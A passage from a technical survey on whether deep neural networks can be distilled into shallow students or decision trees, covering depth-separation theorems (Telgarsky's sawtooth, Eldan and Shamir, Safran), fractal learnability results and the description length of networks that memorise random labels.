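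Under this assumption, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for uniformly distributed inputs. For other distributions, the running time also grows as a power of 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree. This is acceptable for a balanced tree, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of its size, but not for a deep, unbalanced one.

Boix-Adserà tested the method on random trees of depth 2 to 5 with 100 binary features. He trained a network on examples from each tree, then tried to recover the tree from the network. The search kept a fixed number of the best-fitting candidates at each level. With 1,000 candidates, the recovered trees of depth 5 were right on all inputs, to two decimal places, in four of five cases and on 97% in the fifth. That search used about 540,000 probes, compared with roughly 2.5 billion possible sets of conditions. With ten candidates, the recovered trees were right on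 69% to 81% of inputs.

This is good evidence that networks trained on small trees encode the paths linearly. We can infer little from it about a network trained on handwritten digits, which may not compute anything close to a small tree. Boix-Adserà says one should not expect arbitrary networks to have useful simple versions, and he leaves tests on real data to future work. He also considers the harder task of finding the best available tree when no perfect one exists. Some versions of that task are impossible with any finite number of examples.

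An obvious next step is to look for other kinds of simple model inside a network. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to graph neural networks, which apply one rule repeatedly to every vertex of a graph. The rule can be a small tree even if no tree of polynomial size computes the result of applying it several times. A student that also applies the rule repeatedly can therefore stay small when an ordinary tree cannot. However, the paper's algorithm is efficient only for small trees, a fixed number of vertices and a constant number of repetitions.

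### Exact conversion and its cost

A ReLU classifier can be converted into a decision tree that gives the same answer on every input. For any input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and a unit that is off outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree can therefore test the units one after another and then compare the scores.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example of a decision tree with three leaves that always gives the same answer as a network. The network has one hidden unit, which receives the input x₁, and three classes, whose scores are 0.001, 0 and the unit's output. The tree first tests whether x₁ is above zero. If it is not, the unit outputs zero and the tree chooses the first class. Otherwise, the tree tests whether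 x₁ is above 0.001, and chooses the third class if it is and the first if it is not.

For larger networks, Chang and colleagues' algorithm checks before each split whether some input can reach each side, and leaves out any branch that none can reach. The number of nodes then grows as a power of the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers. They converted controllers with two and four inputs, such as one that balances a pole on a cart, in under a minute each. The trees were useful even to people who never read them, because they made it up to 21 times faster to verify that a controller would reach its goal.

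Merging an ensemble of ordinary trees into one tree causes a similar growth in size. A simple way to combine two trees is to attach a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, so the number of leaves in the result is the product of the numbers in the two trees. Ten trees with eight leaves each could produce a single tree with 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion. Many of these branches are contradictory or redundant. The born-again trees algorithm removes as many as possible, but Koch and colleagues show that reducing a tree to its smallest equivalent is NP-hard.

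Exact conversion is impractical for digits. With 784 inputs that can take any values, a single hidden layer of 100 ReLU units can generally produce every combination of units on and off. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and Chang and colleagues' algorithm would create at least one leaf for each. Restricting the inputs to valid pixel values may rule out some combinations, and neighbouring regions with the same answer could share a leaf, but nobody has a practical way to find a tree small enough to read that matches such a network on every picture.

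## Sawtooth functions: a proof that depth can be indispensable

When a shallow image student or a small digit tree fails, no experiment can rule out that a better one exists. For some functions, however, there is a proof that every shallow network of moderate size fails, whatever its weights. The best-known example is a zigzag line that Telgarsky (2015) built in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* by applying one simple rule repeatedly.

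### Folding an interval

The rule is called the tent map. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The second unit is off up to x = ½, so T(x) = 2x. Beyond that point it is on, so T(x) = 2x − 4(x − ½) = 2 − 2x. The graph therefore has two straight pieces, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other falling back to 0.

Applying the map twice gives two tents. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so k applications produce a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces.

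A network can perform each application with one hidden layer of two units, because the next layer can take the weighted sum T(x) as its input. Ten applications take ten hidden layers and 20 units, and the result has 1,024 pieces. (Telgarsky adds another ReLU after each application and counts it as a layer, so his network has 20 layers. Between 0 and 1, the extra ReLU changes nothing, because T(x) is never negative.)

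A network with one hidden layer can only take a weighted sum of its units' outputs. The output of a ReLU unit, plotted against x, is a line with at most one bend, so the sum can bend only where one of these lines does. The sawtooth's 1,024 pieces meet at 1,023 bends, so the shallow network needs at least 1,023 units. For 20 applications, the deep network needs 40 units and the shallow one more than a million.

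### Depths in between

A similar count works for any number of layers. On an interval where every output of one layer is a straight line, the input to each unit in the next layer is also a straight line. Each input crosses zero at most once, so m units can cut the interval into at most m + 1 pieces. A network with l hidden layers of m units therefore has at most (m + 1)ˡ pieces, a slightly tighter bound than Telgarsky's. Adding units to each layer increases the base of this power, while adding layers increases the exponent.

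The table applies this to the sawtooth from 20 applications, which has 1,048,576 pieces. The middle column is for networks that divide the applications equally among their hidden layers. With two hidden layers, for example, each layer performs ten applications at once and needs 1,024 units. The last column gives the fewest units that the bound allows, however they are divided among the layers.

| Hidden layers | Units that are enough | Lower bound on units |
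|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 128 | 124 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |

Adding a second hidden layer helps by far the most, and ten layers do as well as twenty. The sawtooth is therefore very hard for a student with one hidden layer, but much easier for one only somewhat shallower than its teacher.

### Why an approximate copy fails too

Telgarsky shows that a distilled student needs every bend of its sawtooth teacher, even though it only has to approximate the teacher. He proves this by counting how often each function crosses the height ½.

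The sawtooth from ten applications crosses that height once on each of its 1,024 pieces. This divides the interval into 1,025 stretches, on which the sawtooth is alternately below and above ½. A shallow student with 100 units has at most 101 pieces, so it crosses at most 101 times and has at most 102 stretches. While the student stays on one side of ½, the sawtooth keeps switching, so the student is on the wrong side about half the time. At most 101 of the sawtooth's stretches contain a point where the student crosses. Each of the student's 102 stretches may also contain an odd number of the sawtooth's, with one more right than wrong. That leaves at least

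(1,025 − 101 − 102)/2 = 411

stretches, or 40%, on which the student is on the wrong side from end to end. A student that ignored its input and always gave the same answer would be wrong on about 50%.

In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) extended the argument to inputs with any number of dimensions. For every whole number k, he describes a sawtooth that a network with k³ + 4 hidden layers of two units each can compute. Any network with fewer than k hidden layers and at most 2ᵏ units differs from that sawtooth by at least 1/64 on average. For comparison, a constant output of ½ differs from it by ¼ on average.

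The theorem also covers decision trees, even if each test uses a weighted sum of all the inputs. A tree with 100 leaves divides any line through the input space into at most 100 intervals, with a constant output on each, so a tree needs about as many leaves as the sawtooth has pieces to match it. Adding the outputs of several trees helps little, because the sum has at most as many pieces as the trees have leaves in total.

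Removing layers can make a model larger and the rule it follows harder to see. Telgarsky's deep network is easier to understand than its shallow copy because every layer does the same thing. The whole function fits in one line: double x, subtract the result from 2 if it exceeds 1, and repeat ten times. The shallow copy would be a list of more than a thousand units, though a careful reader might notice that the bends are evenly spaced.

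### An absurdly jagged function

The obvious objection is that nobody wants to compute such a function. After ten applications, every segment rises or falls with a slope of 1,024, so changing x by about a thousandth can move the output from 0 to 1. A pixel in an ordinary photograph has 256 possible brightness levels, and this sawtooth would complete two teeth between one level and the next. The proof shows that a deep network can compute this function, but it doesn't show that training would ever produce such a network.

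The advantage of depth also depends on how one measures a network's size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses the size of the weights instead of the number of units. It proves that, by this measure, a network that computes the sawtooth must grow exponentially with the number of applications at every depth, so depth brings little or no benefit. The deep network's weights are only 2 and 4, but their effects multiply from layer to layer. The number of units is probably the more relevant measure for someone who wants to store or read a network.

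### A smoother function that needs a second hidden layer

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, answered the complaint about jaggedness with a function of many inputs. They count the output as a layer, so what they call 3-layer and 2-layer networks have two hidden layers and one. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they construct a function and a probability distribution over its inputs with two properties:

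- A network with two hidden layers can compute the function with a width that grows no faster than d⁵.
- Any network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above some fixed constant, unless its width grows exponentially with d.

The shallow network may use weights of any size and almost any nonlinearity. The function's values stay between −2 and 2. With ReLU units, its steepest slope grows no faster than a fixed power of d, whereas the sawtooth's slope doubles with every application.

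The function depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. It resembles a dartboard in d dimensions, with thin rings on which the value is about +1 or −1. Two hidden layers are enough because the first can approximate the square of each input. The sum of these squares is the squared distance from the origin, which the second layer converts into the value for the corresponding ring.

A network with one hidden layer has to build the dartboard from very different shapes. The output of each unit varies only in the direction of its weights and is constant in every direction at right angles to that, like a sheet of corrugated iron. Eldan and Shamir show that it takes exponentially many such sheets to approximate the rings. Their proof uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves:

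1. Represent each wave by a point. The direction from the origin gives the wave's direction, and the distance gives its frequency.
2. All the waves in a single unit's output lie on one line through the origin. Weighting the function by the chosen input distribution thickens this line into a tube. A shallow network with w units therefore has all its waves inside w tubes.
3. The dartboard looks the same from every side, so its waves are spread evenly over all directions. With suitable signs for the rings, a fixed share of them lie far from the origin.
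4. At that distance, one tube covers only about e^(−d) of all directions. Unless w is exponentially large, the tubes miss nearly all of these waves, and the network cannot reproduce them.

The number of rings grows only as d². The difficulty comes from the enormous number of directions in a high-dimensional space, so the function does not need exponentially many oscillations along any one line.

The input distribution still matters a great deal. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) cites a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues for inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides from −1 to 1. If a function's slope stays below a fixed limit as d grows, a network with one hidden layer of width polynomial in d can approximate it to any fixed accuracy. So a student with one hidden layer may do well on gently varying functions, at least if its transfer set covers the cube evenly and a fixed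 error is acceptable.

### The missing results for deeper networks

Eldan and Shamir separated one hidden layer from two, and Telgarsky separated any fixed number of layers from a growing number. Until 2026, nobody had proved an exponential gap between two larger fixed depths, such as two hidden layers and three, or even two and a hundred.

The sawtooth cannot provide an exponential gap between two fixed depths. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can draw only polynomially many pieces, and a network with one hidden layer can draw the same pieces with polynomially many units. Dartboard functions do not provide such a gap either when the input distribution is also the same in every direction. For that case, *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves, under mild conditions on the function and the distribution,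 that two hidden layers of polynomial width can approximate any dartboard function that a larger fixed number can.

Vardi and Shamir also found a deeper reason for the lack of progress, in the theory of threshold circuits. A threshold circuit is a network whose inputs are bits and whose units, including the output unit, give 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares Telgarsky's theorem with similar older results for circuits. But results about circuits do not automatically apply to networks. Eldan and Shamir give the example of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on, the task that needed a huge decision tree. A small shallow network can do it, but circuits built from simple logic gates need exponential size if their depth is fixed.

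The connection that Vardi and Shamir found runs in the other direction, from networks to circuits. They showed how to imitate a ReLU network of fixed depth with one that works mostly in binary:

1. Round every input to a nearby point on a fine grid and write it as a string of bits.
2. Use threshold units to carry out the original network's multiplications and additions on these bits.
3. Convert the resulting bits back into a number.

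The middle part is a threshold circuit. If someone could always make that circuit shallow without making it too large, the whole network could be shallow too. A proof that some function needs a deep ReLU network would therefore also prove that some function needs a deep threshold circuit. In hidden layers, the consequences are as follows:

| Hidden layers in the ReLU networks shown to be too shallow | Hidden layers in the threshold circuits that would also be too shallow | Why this is hard to prove |
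|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, with weights of any size | Open problem, solved only for weights of polynomial size |
| 4 | 2 | Long-standing open problem |
| 5 or more | 3 or more | The usual methods of proof probably cannot work |

The last row refers to a result by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich from the 1990s. They described a broad class of arguments, called natural proofs, which includes most known ways of showing that a given kind of circuit cannot compute a function. If the circuits can produce pseudorandom functions, which no efficient program can tell apart from random ones, no natural proof can show that a function is beyond them. Threshold circuits with three hidden layers can probably produce pseudorandom functions.

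This barrier does not apply to the gap between two hidden layers and three, which nobody had proved either. It also assumes that the function's values are moderate in size, that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and that the inputs are not concentrated in extremely small regions.

### A gap at every depth

Safran's preprint, from August 2026, claims an exponential gap between every pair of neighbouring depths. Safran counts the output as a layer, so his depth k means k − 1 hidden layers. In hidden layers, his main theorem states that for every h ≥ 1 and every number of inputs d ≥ 2, there is a function with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1 such that:

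- A network with h + 1 hidden layers computes it exactly, with a width of at most a constant times d⁴.
- Every network with h hidden layers and a width of at most 2ᵈ/(2dh) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

With 100 inputs, a student with two hidden layers would need a width above 3 × 10²⁷ to get below this error. Always outputting ½ gives an error of 1/12, and a narrower student can reduce that by at most half.

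The construction starts from another tent, 1 − |x₁| for x₁ between −1 and 1, which doesn't depend on the other inputs. A network without hidden layers can only compute a weighted sum plus a constant. Its best approximation to this tent is the constant ½, which has an error of 1/12.

Safran then uses a map similar to Telgarsky's tent map, but in d dimensions. The tent map stretches each half of an interval over the whole interval, so any function applied afterwards appears twice. Safran's map takes 2ᵈ tiny cubes, one near each corner of a larger cube, and stretches each of them over the whole larger cube, so any function applied afterwards appears 2ᵈ times. Computing the map takes one hidden layer, and repeating it h times produces the target function.

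Each unit in the student's first layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in d dimensions. Safran shifts the tiny cubes slightly off the corners, because otherwise a single hyperplane could pass through half of them and a few units might reach them all. After the shift, no hyperplane can meet more than d cubes, so a first layer with w units reaches at most wd of the 2ᵈ cubes.

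Inside a cube that the first layer misses, each of its units is either always on or always off. The layer computes only weighted sums there, and the next layer can absorb it. In that cube, the student has effectively lost a hidden layer, and it still has to match the function from one step earlier in the construction. Repeating the argument removes all its hidden layers and leaves it trying to match a tent with a weighted sum. Safran concludes that the student's error is at least

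(1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)ʰ,

which is at least 1/24 for every width that the theorem allows.

The preprint has a single author and mentions no independent check of the proof. The main argument is short and fairly elementary, so specialists should be able to verify it without much difficulty. The most intricate part is the lemma that shifts the cubes, because it must ensure that no hyperplane meets too many of them.

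### Inputs at an exponential distance

Even if the proof is right, it does not solve the open problems about threshold circuits. The argument needs exponentially small cubes, so Safran enlarges the whole construction to keep the slope at most 1. This moves all the inputs exponentially far from the origin, spread evenly over 2^(dh) separate cubes at a distance of at least 2^(chd³) for some constant c. That violates Vardi and Shamir's condition that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance, so their reduction to circuits does not apply.

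A version of the complaint about the sawtooth therefore applies here too. Shrinking the inputs back to an ordinary cube would make the function exponentially steep. Even with a dozen inputs, the distances in Safran's construction exceed the largest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store. The theorem settles what networks can do in principle, but its functions are even further from anything an engineer would distil than Telgarsky's sawtooth. No one yet knows whether a similar gap exists for moderate slopes and distances. Safran suggests starting by comparing networks with two and three hidden layers, where no circuit barrier is known.

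He already has a result at that depth for exact copies of a much gentler function. The function takes d inputs between −1 and 1, its values lie between 0 and 1, and its slope is at most 2√d. A network with three hidden layers can compute it with width polynomial in d, but a network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer to match it on all these inputs.

The proof uses exponentially many points where the function has a kind of crease that no network with one hidden layer can reproduce. At each of these points, some unit in the first layer must switch on or off, since otherwise the next layer could absorb the first and leave only one hidden layer to form the crease. No hyperplane passes through more than d of the points, so the first layer needs exponentially many units. Safran does not show that the function is hard to approximate, so a student with two hidden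 layers might miss all these creases and still be close enough to its teacher for most purposes.

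## Fractal data: whether training ever produces a function that needs depth

A proof that some function needs depth matters for distillation only if training can produce a teacher that computes it. Telgarsky chose the weights of his sawtooth network by hand. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) asked whether gradient descent could find weights like these from examples. For one family of data, they proved that gradient descent almost certainly fails in the cases where shallow networks do worst.

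### Labels from a fractal

The paper's simplest data come from the Cantor set. The construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1, removes the middle third, and then repeatedly removes the middle third of each remaining piece. After n rounds, 2ⁿ short intervals remain. An input is a positive example if it lies in one of these intervals and a negative one if it lies in a gap. Half of the examples are positive.

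A deep network can undo the rounds one at a time. It stretches the left and right thirds so that each covers the whole interval, and marks anything in the middle third as negative. This operation is much like the tent map, and the network repeats it for the next round. Each round takes two hidden layers of 10 units each, so 20 rounds take 40 hidden layers and 400 units.

A network with one hidden layer needs a separate straight piece for each of the 2ⁿ intervals, because a straight line can't be positive on two intervals and negative in the gap between them. For 20 rounds, the network needs more than a million units.

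### How much depends on fine detail

The early rounds leave wide gaps and the late rounds leave narrow ones, so the difficulty for a shallow network depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. A simple rule is to stop after j rounds and label every remaining point positive. This rule is right about every positive example and about the negatives in gaps from the first j rounds, but wrong about the negatives in narrower gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call its accuracy as a function of j the approximation curve, P(j). The curve rises from ½ at j = 0 to 1 at j = n.

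Suppose there are ten rounds and the network has one hidden layer of 63 units. If the negatives are spread evenly over the rounds, the network can apply the five-round rule, which is right on 75% of examples.

If all the negatives come from the last round of gaps, the curve stays at ½ until the end. After nine rounds, 512 intervals remain, each with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The network's output changes sign at most 64 times, so on at least 448 of these intervals it gives the same answer throughout and is wrong on half the examples. This limits its overall accuracy to at most about 56%.

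### Why training stalls

The same deep network fits the labels perfectly in both cases, but gradient descent is much less likely to find it when the negatives lie in the narrowest gaps. A ReLU network with random weights has a limited number of bends. The intervals left after j rounds have a total length of only (2/3)ʲ, so for large j there is probably no bend inside any of them, and the network is a straight line on each. If each interval contains equally many positives and negatives, with the same average position, their effects on every weight cancel, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights.

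Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove this for small random weights, fixed biases and the hinge loss, max(1 − yŷ, 0), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and ŷ is the network's output. With probability at least 1 − δ, no weight has a gradient larger than 5(P(j) − ½), for any j below n and above

log(4tk²/δ) / log(3/2).

k is the width of the network and t is its number of layers, including the output. For 100 hidden layers of 100 units and δ = 1%, the threshold is about 49. A fractal with 50 rounds and all its negatives in the last round would therefore stop this network from training 99% of the time, although the network has more than enough capacity to represent it.

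The proof covers exact gradients. For the noisy gradients used in practice, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue less formally that the loss is flat almost everywhere, so random steps are unlikely to help. The example is also unrealistic. The intervals left after 50 rounds are about 10⁻²⁴ wide, so over most of the range, neighboring intervals are too close together to distinguish in standard double-precision arithmetic.

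### Experiments with five rounds

The experiments used two-dimensional fractals with only five rounds. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained each network for a million steps on 50,000 examples and tested it on 5,000 others. They recorded the best test accuracy during each run, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high. These are the results for 400 units per layer:

| Fractal | One hidden layer, negatives spread evenly | Five hidden layers, negatives spread evenly | Five hidden layers, negatives in fine detail |
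|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional Cantor set | 74% | 98% | 61% |
| Pentaflake | 76% | 90% | 54% |
| Vicsek fractal | 68% | 86% | 59% |

When the negatives were spread evenly, training succeeded and depth clearly helped. On the Cantor set, a network with five hidden layers of 20 units reached 87%, the same as one with two hidden layers of 400 units, but used only about 1% as many parameters.

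When the fractals had fine detail, the deep network did little better than chance on three of the four. The Sierpinski triangle was the exception, perhaps because it has only 243 pieces after five rounds, compared with 1,024 for the Cantor set.

The drop from 98% to 61% on the Cantor set was a failure to find good weights when training on the fine data, rather than a lack of capacity. The labelling rule is the same in both versions, and no kind of example is more than five times as common in the fine version. The weights that reached 98% would therefore have at most five times the error rate on the fine data, which means an accuracy of at least 87%, allowing for rounding.

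### A general theorem

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that on other data too, gradient descent on a deep network will fail if shallow networks hardly beat chance. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this for a much wider class of functions.

They consider a sequence of target functions f₁, f₂, … that may become harder as n grows, such as sawtooths with 2ⁿ pieces. A network that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1. A family of networks weakly approximates the sequence if there is a polynomial p such that, for every n, some network in the family has a loss of at most

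1 − 1/p(n)

on fₙ. The advantage over the zero output may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some polynomial.

The theorem concerns targets that networks with two hidden layers cannot weakly approximate, even when their width grows faster than any polynomial in n. On such targets, gradient descent barely reduces the loss of a deep network in any polynomial number of steps. This holds under the following assumptions:

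- The inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube with a fixed number of dimensions.
- The deep network has polynomially many parameters, and each step uses the exact gradient over all inputs, with a learning rate that is at most polynomial.
- Near the starting weights, the network's output changes at a limited rate as the weights change. Its derivative with respect to each weight is also bounded and changes at a limited rate as the input changes. Standard random weights meet this condition if the network is wide enough and its units are smooth, but the proof does not cover ReLU.

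The proof shows that the gradient starts out tiny and stays tiny:

1. Write g for the network's output and θᵢ for one of its weights. As long as the hinge loss is above zero on every input, the gradient for that weight is −E[f(x) · ∂g(x)/∂θᵢ], where E is the average over inputs.
2. The derivative ∂g(x)/∂θᵢ is itself a function of the input, and it changes at a limited rate. A wide network with two hidden layers can approximate it by dividing the cube into small cells and giving each cell a constant value.
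3. By assumption, no such network has a noticeable correlation with the target. The derivative therefore has none either, and the gradient is tiny.
4. Tiny steps leave the weights close to where they started, so the same argument applies at the next step.

A deep network can therefore begin to learn a target only if the target is at least slightly correlated with a function that a shallower network can compute. The sawtooth has no such correlation, so gradient descent will not learn it, even with a network deep enough to represent it. No teacher trained this way would compute the sawtooth, so it is largely not a concern for distillation.

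Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions, however, because engineers estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples. Malach and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that networks trained on one example at a time can carry out any efficient learning algorithm. Proving that such training cannot succeed would require unproven assumptions, such as those used in cryptography.

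A function may not be learnable even if a shallow network can approximate it well. For example, a small shallow network can compute whether an odd number of the bits in a given subset are on. But Malach and colleagues show that when the subset is unknown, no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from approximate averages over the data, without seeing individual examples.

### Slightly better than chance

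Weak approximation is a very low standard for a student. If a student always outputs +1 or −1, its hinge loss is twice its error rate. With n = 20 and p(n) = n², the definition requires a loss of at most 1 − 1/400, so a student that is right on 50.125% of inputs would pass. If the teacher had learned the target perfectly, such a student would disagree with it almost half the time. Even the CIFAR-10 students with one hidden layer were not faithful copies, though they did far better than chance.

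The theorem also allows the shallow network to have two hidden layers and an enormous width, so even a successfully trained teacher is not guaranteed to have a student that is both small and faithful.

### A ball with a sharp edge

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found a function that a deeper network can learn by gradient descent but that a network with one hidden layer can approximate only roughly. The function takes d inputs and outputs 1 inside a ball of radius between 1 and 2 around the origin, and 0 outside it.

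The deeper network has a hidden layer of smooth units and a clipped output, which replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The shallow network has one hidden layer and no clipping. Safran and Lee prove limits on the shallow network for two input distributions:

- In the first distribution, some inputs lie extremely far from the origin. The shallow network's mean squared error is at least c/d⁴, for some constant c, unless its width grows exponentially with d.
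- In the second, each input is the sum of two random points on the unit sphere. If gradient descent trains the shallow network with a suitably small learning rate, reaching an error ε of 1/400 or less takes a running time exponential in roughly the smaller of d and 1/√ε.

For both distributions, gradient descent can bring the deeper network's error below any ε > 0 with high probability, using a width, number of examples and number of steps that are polynomial in d and 1/ε. Training changes only the output weights and leaves the hidden layer at its random starting values. The proof requires data that look the same in every direction from the origin, with a fixed share of inputs within a distance of 2 and not too many at large distances.

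The second limit leaves open whether a shallow network with enormous weights could do better. Safran and Lee also note that, on a bounded region, a shallow network can reach any fixed error with width polynomial in d, but the width grows exponentially as the error shrinks.

These limits apply to squared error, not to a student that only has to agree with the teacher about which inputs are inside the ball. Clipping never moves an output across ½, so removing it from the trained teacher leaves a network with one hidden layer that classifies every input the same way. This student does not reproduce the teacher's flat values of 0 and 1.

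That option is not available when the function's values themselves matter. *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023) proves that training can find a close approximation to ReLU(1 − ‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. This function falls linearly from 1 at the origin to 0 at a distance of 1, and no network of moderate size with one hidden layer can approximate it closely. The training here can change all the layers substantially.

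### Functions learned level by level

A preprint from July 2026 presents a more serious problem for shallow students. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) study functions of d inputs, each +1 or −1. With eight inputs, the function is a weighted sum of products at three levels, which cover four pairs, two groups of four, and all eight inputs. The weights give every level the same share of the function's average squared value. The number of levels is log₂ d, so 1,024 inputs give ten.

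A deep network can learn the pairs first, multiply them to get the groups of four, and continue upwards. Ren and colleagues prove that a network with one more layer than the function has levels can do this with polynomially many units, examples and steps. They also prove that, for large d, a network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, smooth units and weights of moderate size has a mean squared error of at least 1/16, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. Such a network behaves almost like a polynomial of degree well below √d, and a polynomial of that degree has no correlation with a product of √d or more inputs.

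This fits the idea that learning needs a shallow starting point. A shallow network can easily learn the pairs, and a deep network can then build on them, much as it builds on the wide gaps in the fractal data. But a shallow student can't reproduce what the teacher learns at the higher levels.

The result applies to a deep network trained one layer at a time by a method designed for the proof, whereas engineers normally train all layers together. The inputs are random bits, and the lower bound doesn't cover ReLU units. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn data generated by a simple layered grammar, which is somewhat closer to language. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples to learn that data is still a conjecture.

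### Which students the theory guarantees

If a teacher has made progress under the assumptions of the 2021 theorem, the theorem guarantees a very wide student with two hidden layers that does slightly better than chance. The guarantee is stronger for fractal data with mostly coarse detail. A student can reach an accuracy of P(j) with one hidden layer of about 2ʲ⁺¹ units in the one-dimensional case, whether or not anyone can train the teacher.

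None of these theorems guarantees a small student that agrees with its teacher on nearly all inputs. The functions built from products also show that, at least when the units are smooth, a student of fixed depth, polynomial width and moderate weights cannot match every teacher that training can produce. A real shallow student that learns quickly and then stops improving may have reached such a limit, or its own training may have failed. Using the theory to tell which happened would require knowing much more about the teacher's function than anyone knows about an image classifier.

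## Memorised random labels: functions with no short description

A simple calculation gives a minimum size for any faithful copy of an image classifier that has memorised random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several such classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with a class drawn at random, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "ship". They then trained standard networks on these pictures with the same settings as for the true labels.

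| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on the random training labels | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolution | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Test accuracy was at chance level, since random labels contain nothing that carries over to new pictures. Training took only a few times longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures, a larger network memorised 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that limited capacity cannot explain why networks do well on new pictures. The same small Inception network could have memorised the true labels too, but when it was trained on them it classified about 86% of the test pictures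 correctly.

Depth was not essential for memorising, since a network with one hidden layer of 512 units learned nearly all the labels. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any desired outputs on n different inputs of d numbers each:

1. Choose d weights that give every input a different weighted sum. This puts the inputs in order along a line.
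2. Create one ReLU unit per input, all using this same weighted sum, and place each unit's bend just before its own input on the line.
3. Set the output weights in order along the line. Each unit affects only its own input and later ones, so its weight can correct the output there without disturbing the earlier ones.

The pictures in this experiment had 2,352 colour values after cropping, so 102,352 weights would be enough to fit all 50,000 labels if the output gives the class number. A shallow student with 50,000 hidden units can therefore match all the memorised labels.

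### How much a copy has to carry

A surrogate that matches the network on all 50,000 pictures must contain the whole table of labels in some form. With ten equally likely classes, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so the table takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, even if the reader already has the pictures in order. At seven bits per character, that is nearly 24,000 characters of text with no redundancy. The same minimum applies to a decision tree, a list of rules or another network.

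Most functions have no short description because there are far more functions than short descriptions. A function that takes four bits and answers yes or no has 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. If a description is a string of bits, there is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 512 of length nine, for a total of 1,023 descriptions shorter than 10 bits. Each describes at most one function, so at most 1.6% of the functions have a description that short. A different description language could assign the short descriptions to different functions, but it could not create more of them.

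CIFAR-10 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of labels. Fewer than one in a million of them have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full 166,096 bits.

A surrogate that only has to match 90% of the labels still needs about 127,000 bits for nearly all tables. One description can serve every table that differs from the surrogate's output in at most 5,000 places. There are about 2³⁹³⁰⁰ such tables, so allowing these errors saves only about 39,300 bits.

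These figures apply to truly random labels. Programmers usually draw random labels with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If Zhang and colleagues did so, the generator's code and the seed would describe their whole table in far fewer than 166,000 bits. But someone who had only the network and did not know which generator to try would be unlikely to find that description.

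Distillation can still copy memorised labels into a student of the same size. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher to memorise random labels from three classes, then trained students on 60% of the examples. Students trained on the labels alone were right on about 30% of the held-out examples, which is no better than guessing. Those trained on the teacher's probabilities were right on about 50%.

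In another experiment, the teacher was a small transformer that had memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic (where only the remainder after division by 113 counts) but had not yet learned the general rule. With a temperature of 10 and enough examples, students correctly answered every held-out sum that the teacher had memorised, but did about as badly as the teacher on sums it had never seen. Evidently, a teacher's probabilities on some inputs can reveal its answers on others, even when those answers follow no rule that the teacher has learned. The student is no simpler than the teacher, because it has the same information.

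### Description length and the limits theorem

The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

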